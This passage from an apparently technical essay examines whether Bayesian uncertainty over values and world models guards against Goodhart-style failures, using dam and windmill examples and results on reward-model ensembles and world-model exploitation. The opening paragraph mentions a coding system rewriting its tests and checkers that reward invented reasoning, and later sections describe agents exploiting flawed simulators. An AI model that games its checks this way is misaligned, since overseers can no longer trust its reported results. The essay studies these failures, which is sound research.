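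Replacing learned scores with checks that a program can run, such as unit tests for code, removes some of these errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that such checks are still narrow. A checker that reads only the final answer to a math problem gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A coding system might also rewrite the tests. Five checkers that read only the final answer would agree on both math solutions, so an ensemble of them would show no uncertainty.

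### What the results mean for the Bayesian argument

Aouad and colleagues prove a version of the result that optimizing under a correct posterior doesn't lead to predictable disappointment. In their model, if each answer's proxy score is the exact posterior mean of its gold score given the comparisons, the expected gold score equals the expected proxy score under every policy. As optimization pressure increases, the expected gold score may level off, but it can't fall.

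The falling curves in the experiments therefore don't count against the theorem. They suggest that the reward models aren't exact posterior means, and nobody claimed they were. Researchers deliberately rule out realizability in these tests by making the gold model much larger than the proxies, to imitate preferences too complicated for any proxy to represent.

The likelihood is often wrong as well. When Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random, the better answer won 75% of comparisons however much better it was. No reward model can fit that under the Bradley–Terry rule, which implies that if X beats Y 75% of the time and Y beats Z 75% of the time, X beats Z 90% of the time. Aouad and colleagues drew the labels for their noisy-label test from the Bradley–Terry rule itself, so the assumed likelihood was right in that test.

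Each experiment uses only one gold model, and even an exact Bayesian agent could do badly against a particular gold model, as the agent in the Hold/Build example does when B is true. A fair test of the theorem would draw many gold models from the agent's prior, but it would confirm only what the proof already guarantees.

Comparing ways of combining the scores may be more informative. If the five reward models were an accurate posterior, maximizing their mean would do at least as well on average as any cautious rule. When a variance penalty beats the mean, as it did in the reinforcement learning runs of Coste and colleagues, the five equal weights are a poor posterior for that problem. We can't tell from this comparison whether the cause is the prior or the small number of samples. Coste and colleagues found little difference between four members and five. Eisenstein and colleagues gained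 more by varying the pretraining, which changes the hypotheses a reward model is likely to learn. Both results suggest that the range of hypotheses matters more than the number of samples, though neither experiment was meant to separate the two.

The successes are weak evidence for a correct prior, for a similar reason. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between members but leaves the errors they share. If five models all overrate long answers, their mean will still beat a single model because it has less random error, and an evaluator that also overrates long answers will record the improvement as real.

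These experiments also report average scores over many prompts. Such an average can hide a rare disaster, just as the average over a million plans hid the errors on the unfamiliar ones.

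## Wrong predictions about the world

An agent can also be wrong about what its actions will cause, and correct beliefs about values don't protect it from that. Suppose it knows that a dam is worth 10 to people if it holds and −50 if it fails, and that leaving the river alone is worth 0. The agent puts the chance of failure at 2%, so it values the dam at 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−50) = 8.8 and builds it. If the chance is really 30%, the dam's expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8. On average, the agent gets 16.8 less than it expected and 8 less than if it had left the river alone.

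Considering a range of value hypotheses wouldn't have stopped the agent from building the dam. Suppose it were unsure how bad a failed dam is and considered every value from −10 to −400. At a 2% chance of failure, even −400 leaves the dam worth 9.8 − 8 = 1.8, so the agent builds it no matter how it weights the hypotheses. It would hold back only if their average were below −490. Asking people about their values wouldn't help either, because they would only confirm that a failed dam is terrible.

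### How a search finds risks that the agent underrates

An agent that searches over many plans is likely to mistake a 30% risk for a 2% risk somewhere, even if it would rarely do so for any single plan. Suppose every design for the dam has a 30% chance of failing. The agent estimates the odds of failure separately for each design, with a normally distributed error in the log odds. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the estimated odds are within a factor of 2.7 of the true odds about two thirds of the time. The agent builds if its lowest estimate of the chance of failure is under one in six, the risk at which a dam breaks even.

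| Designs compared | Typical lowest estimate of the chance of failure | Value the agent expects | Chance that it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | −8 | 22% |
| 10 | 8% | 5 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9 | almost 100% |

The dam's true value is −8 in every row. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, but here the agent's goal is correct and the errors are in its predictions.

### Early experiments with learned world models

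In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent trains or plans inside a learned world model, usually a neural network that predicts the results of each action. Researchers call it model exploitation when the agent does well in the model only because the model is wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions agents that pass through walls in a simulated maze, and a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along. A better account of human values would not have corrected the car's failure to model the pedestrian.

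*World Models* (2018) describes a well-known early case. The researchers recorded 10,000 random plays of a game based on *Doom*, in which the player dodges fireballs, and trained a network to imitate the game. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In some runs the agent learned to move in ways that kept the imitation's monsters from ever firing, or that put out fireballs as they formed. Making the imitation more random made such tricks harder to find. The scores below are time steps survived, up to a maximum of about 2,100.

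| Randomness setting | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, slightly better than the agent with the nearly perfect score in the imagined game.

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, explain why the usual checks for overfitting don't catch the model errors that an agent exploits. The checks show that a model predicts well on data like its training data, but training an agent against the model pushes the agent toward situations where data are scarce. In a simulated swimming task with a single model, the agent's predicted performance rose during training while its actual performance fell. Training against more models at once, from 5 to 10 to 20, gave steadily better results.

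### Planners that search for longer

Planners that use recent image-based world models get a picture of the desired result and look for actions whose predicted outcome resembles it, so there is little doubt about the goal. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested such planners by carrying out the current best plan after every round of the search. In a task where an agent has to get through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model's estimate of how far the plan would end from the goal kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved.

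Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in planning, and the other six lost at most 8%. On the door task, the model's estimate distinguished failing plans from working ones about as well as chance, and the predicted endings of nearly all the failing plans looked as realistic as real images, so there was almost no warning of failure. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the losses on that task only from 52% to 37%.

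One remedy uses a small extra network to infer which actions would have produced the predicted images. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised final success on the door task from 39% to 76% without changing the world model.

Searching more widely doesn't always hurt. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compares a small search with one about 28 times as large. On a task of pushing a block into place, the larger search raised the success of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. On the door task, it raised success with a model of the same type from 16% to 65%. Zhang and Li used a separately trained version of that model, and Tian and colleagues trace the failures they saw to position labels in the training data that disagree with the images, which may explain the difference between the two results. Comparing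 only two search sizes could also miss a peak between them.

Zhang and Li also separated bad predictions from a bad measure of success. They used the planner's measure to rank plans by their actual results instead of their predicted ones. On a maze task, this removed about 90% of the loss from choosing the wrong plan, so most of that loss came from bad predictions. On the block task, it removed less than 10%. The loss there came mostly from how the planner measured distance from the goal, which is an ordinary proxy failure that better predictions wouldn't fix.

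Replanning corrects many errors because the agent sees what happened and plans again from there. On the maze task, it raised success from 77% to 91%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little difference between predicted and actual rewards on a simulated balancing task, and attributes this to looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. Neither method helps with a dam, because replanning after the dam has failed is too late.

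Robots that train in imagination over long tasks are more exposed to wrong predictions. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model that shows a robot grasping an object when the real robot misses it. An earlier method that trained robots inside a fixed video model raised average success from 40.5% to 50.9%, but gained nothing on the longest tasks. Jiang and colleagues reached an average of 69.5%, with 35.8% on the longest tasks compared with 13.8%. They used a more stable video model, started many imagined runs close to the difficult moments, and retrained the model on the improved robot's behavior.

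### How small errors add up

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. It proves that, apart from trivial cases, every model whose ranking of policies differs from the true ranking is exploitable once the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. This holds even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies. But the misranking may be tiny, so the paper also works out how large it can be.

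Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than one in 10,000. Rearranging the paper's formula gives the largest possible reversal, which is the largest amount by which one policy can score higher than another under the model while scoring lower by the same amount in reality.

| Steps the agent effectively looks ahead | Largest possible reversal | As a share of the highest possible total |
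|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

An agent planning for humanity's long-term future would be near the bottom of this table, even if its model were almost exact at every step. The limit on the error also has to hold in every situation the agent could reach, including those it has no data on.

### Acting on something that only accompanies what people value

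Some mistakes about consequences persist however much data of the same kind an agent gets. Suppose 80% of dams are sound and get no repairs, and 1% of these fail. The other 20% have cracks. Engineers repair them, and 10% fail, but 40% would fail without repairs. In the records, unrepaired dams fail far less often than repaired ones. An agent that concludes that leaving dams unrepaired prevents failures will cancel all repairs and expect the overall failure rate to drop from 2.8% to 1%. The rate will instead rise to 8.8%. The agent wants exactly what people want and predicts the records perfectly, but it treats the lack of repairs as a cause of safety when it is only a sign that a dam was already sound.

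Manheim and Garrabrant point out that acting can also change a relationship that the agent had understood correctly. For example, someone who uses wind records to choose windmill sites has to allow for the windmills' effect on the wind. Manheim raised this in a comment on Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. He thought Armstrong's model left out cases in which relationships between important variables change after optimization or actions have perverse effects. Armstrong replied that an agent that expects such a change, and includes it in its utility function, will behave more conservatively.

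An example supports him. Suppose a windmill costs 4 and produces 10 on its own, but each additional mill reduces the output of every other mill by 0.1. An agent with room for 100 mills that overlooks this effect builds them all, expecting a profit of 600, and loses 390. The best number is about 30, for a profit of 93. An agent that thinks the effect has an even chance of being real builds 60 and makes 6 if it is real. Even a rough suspicion prevents most of the damage. But the agent has to have thought of the effect, and in this example it also had to know roughly how strong the effect would be.

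Manheim also thinks that uncertainty helps with causal mistakes. In a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he argues that acting on the real cause of something good tends to raise every measure associated with it, while acting on one measure usually raises only that measure. An agent that doesn't know which sign of a sound dam matters would then prefer to strengthen the wall, because that improves all the signs. He wasn't sure how to show this in general and suggested testing it on randomly generated causal networks.

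### A joint distribution over values and worlds

The Bayesian reply is to treat predictions the same way as values. The agent gives a probability to every pair of a value hypothesis v and a world model w, and values an action at

the sum over all pairs of P(v, w) × (what the action is worth under v if w is true).

The proof that there is no predictable disappointment or avoidable loss then works as before, with the true pair in place of the true values. In the dam example, suppose the rock is equally likely to be solid, which gives the dam a 2% chance of failing, or to have a fault, which gives it a 58% chance. An agent with these beliefs puts the chance of failure at 30%, values the dam at −8 and does not build it.

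The agent needs joint probabilities over people's values and facts about the world because the same evidence can bear on both. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to people preferring a wild river to a dam and, independently, a 10% probability to a fault in the rock. It asks someone who knows the rock whether to build. She says no 5% of the time if she wants the dam and the rock is solid, and 90% of the time otherwise. If she says no, the probabilities of a wild-river preference and of a fault each rise to 43%. If the agent then learns that she does want a dam, the probability of a fault rises to 67%. An agent certain that the rock was solid would have attributed her refusal entirely to a preference for a wild river, and might later build on the same rock for someone else.

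Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this reply in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their agents learn from a fixed set of recordings. Most methods for this setting penalize actions the recordings don't cover. Ni and colleagues instead trained an ensemble of models that predict both rewards and events, treated the ensemble as a posterior, and maximized the average return.

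An example with two slot machines shows the difference between cautious and Bayesian agents. The recordings cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently cautious agent never tries the other. The Bayesian agent tries it briefly and keeps whichever is better, so it loses a little if the new machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. On 33 standard datasets, the Bayesian method roughly matched the leading cautious methods and beat the best previous results on seven. It did best where the recordings showed mostly poor behavior.

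Without the penalties, though, the agents tended to overestimate long-run rewards. Longer imagined runs reduced this because the agent relied less on its estimate of rewards after the run ended. But prediction errors grow over long runs, so Ni and colleagues cut each run short when the ensemble's members disagreed too much. In effect, the agent relies on its posterior only where the models agree. If every member learned from the same mislabeled data, as on the door task, they would probably agree on the same mistake.

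An earlier result by Kurutach and colleagues suggests that averaging over models isn't enough when the models are a crude posterior. When an agent was trained on its average result across simulated runs that each used one model throughout, it could still overfit to particular models. Switching to a random model at every step worked better. Trying out something unfamiliar is also harmless with a slot machine but not with a dam.

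Another approach is to correct the world model with human judgment. Bhamidipaty and colleagues have a judge choose the more physically realistic of two imagined runs. They warn against asking which run is better, since a judge may prefer the one that reaches the goal sooner by going through a wall. In mazes of 100 squares, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. A program stood in for the human judge. The method targets only glaring errors, so it isn't designed to catch something like a crack inside a dam.

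### An agent inside the world it models

Demski objects that an agent is too small a part of the world to write down the right distribution, and this objection applies to the joint distribution too. The world contains the agent, as well as people and machines that may be trying to predict the agent. The laws of physics might fit on a page, but an agent can't use them to calculate the future of everything, including its own calculations. So the hypotheses the agent can use won't include the true one.

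Armstrong proposes a process that defines values, but a process can't define facts about the world in the same way, because whether the rock is solid doesn't depend on a definition. The agent he proposes, which recognizes problems as they come up, would see that a failed dam is bad but wouldn't foresee the failure.

A false model can still be good enough. Engineers' models of dams leave out nearly everything in the world, yet they work well for familiar designs. They become less reliable when a search moves beyond those designs. An agent could set aside some probability for causes of failure it hasn't thought of. If it gave them a 16% chance of bringing the dam down, it would leave the river alone. But leaving the river alone may also have effects it hasn't thought of, and an equal allowance for every option wouldn't change the ranking. The agent would need a larger allowance for unfamiliar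 plans, which can be hard to recognize. In Tian and colleagues' results, the predicted endings of the failing plans looked familiar.

### When uncertainty about values still helps

Uncertainty about values can indirectly prevent a bad dam by giving the agent a reason to ask or wait. Suppose the agent is certain that the chance of failure is 2%, but gives a 20% probability to people preferring a wild river, in which case the dam is worth −30 whether or not it holds. Otherwise, building has an expected value of 8.8. Building without asking is then worth 0.8 × 8.8 + 0.2 × (−30) = 1.04, while asking first and getting a reliable answer is worth 0.8 × 8.8 = 7.04. So the agent asks an engineer whether to build, and she says no because she knows about a fault in the rock. The agent wrongly concludes that people want a wild river, but it doesn't build. Waiting can also help by accident, if a survey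 finds the fault while the agent is still learning what people want.

This protection ends once the agent is sure about values, and it also depends on what the agent asks. If the agent asks only whether people prefer a wild river, the engineer will say no and the agent will build. If she explains that the rock has a fault, an agent that is certain of its 2% estimate will attribute her refusal to a factual mistake, infer that she would welcome a dam that held, and build it anyway. An agent that also doubted its world model would treat her explanation as evidence about the rock.
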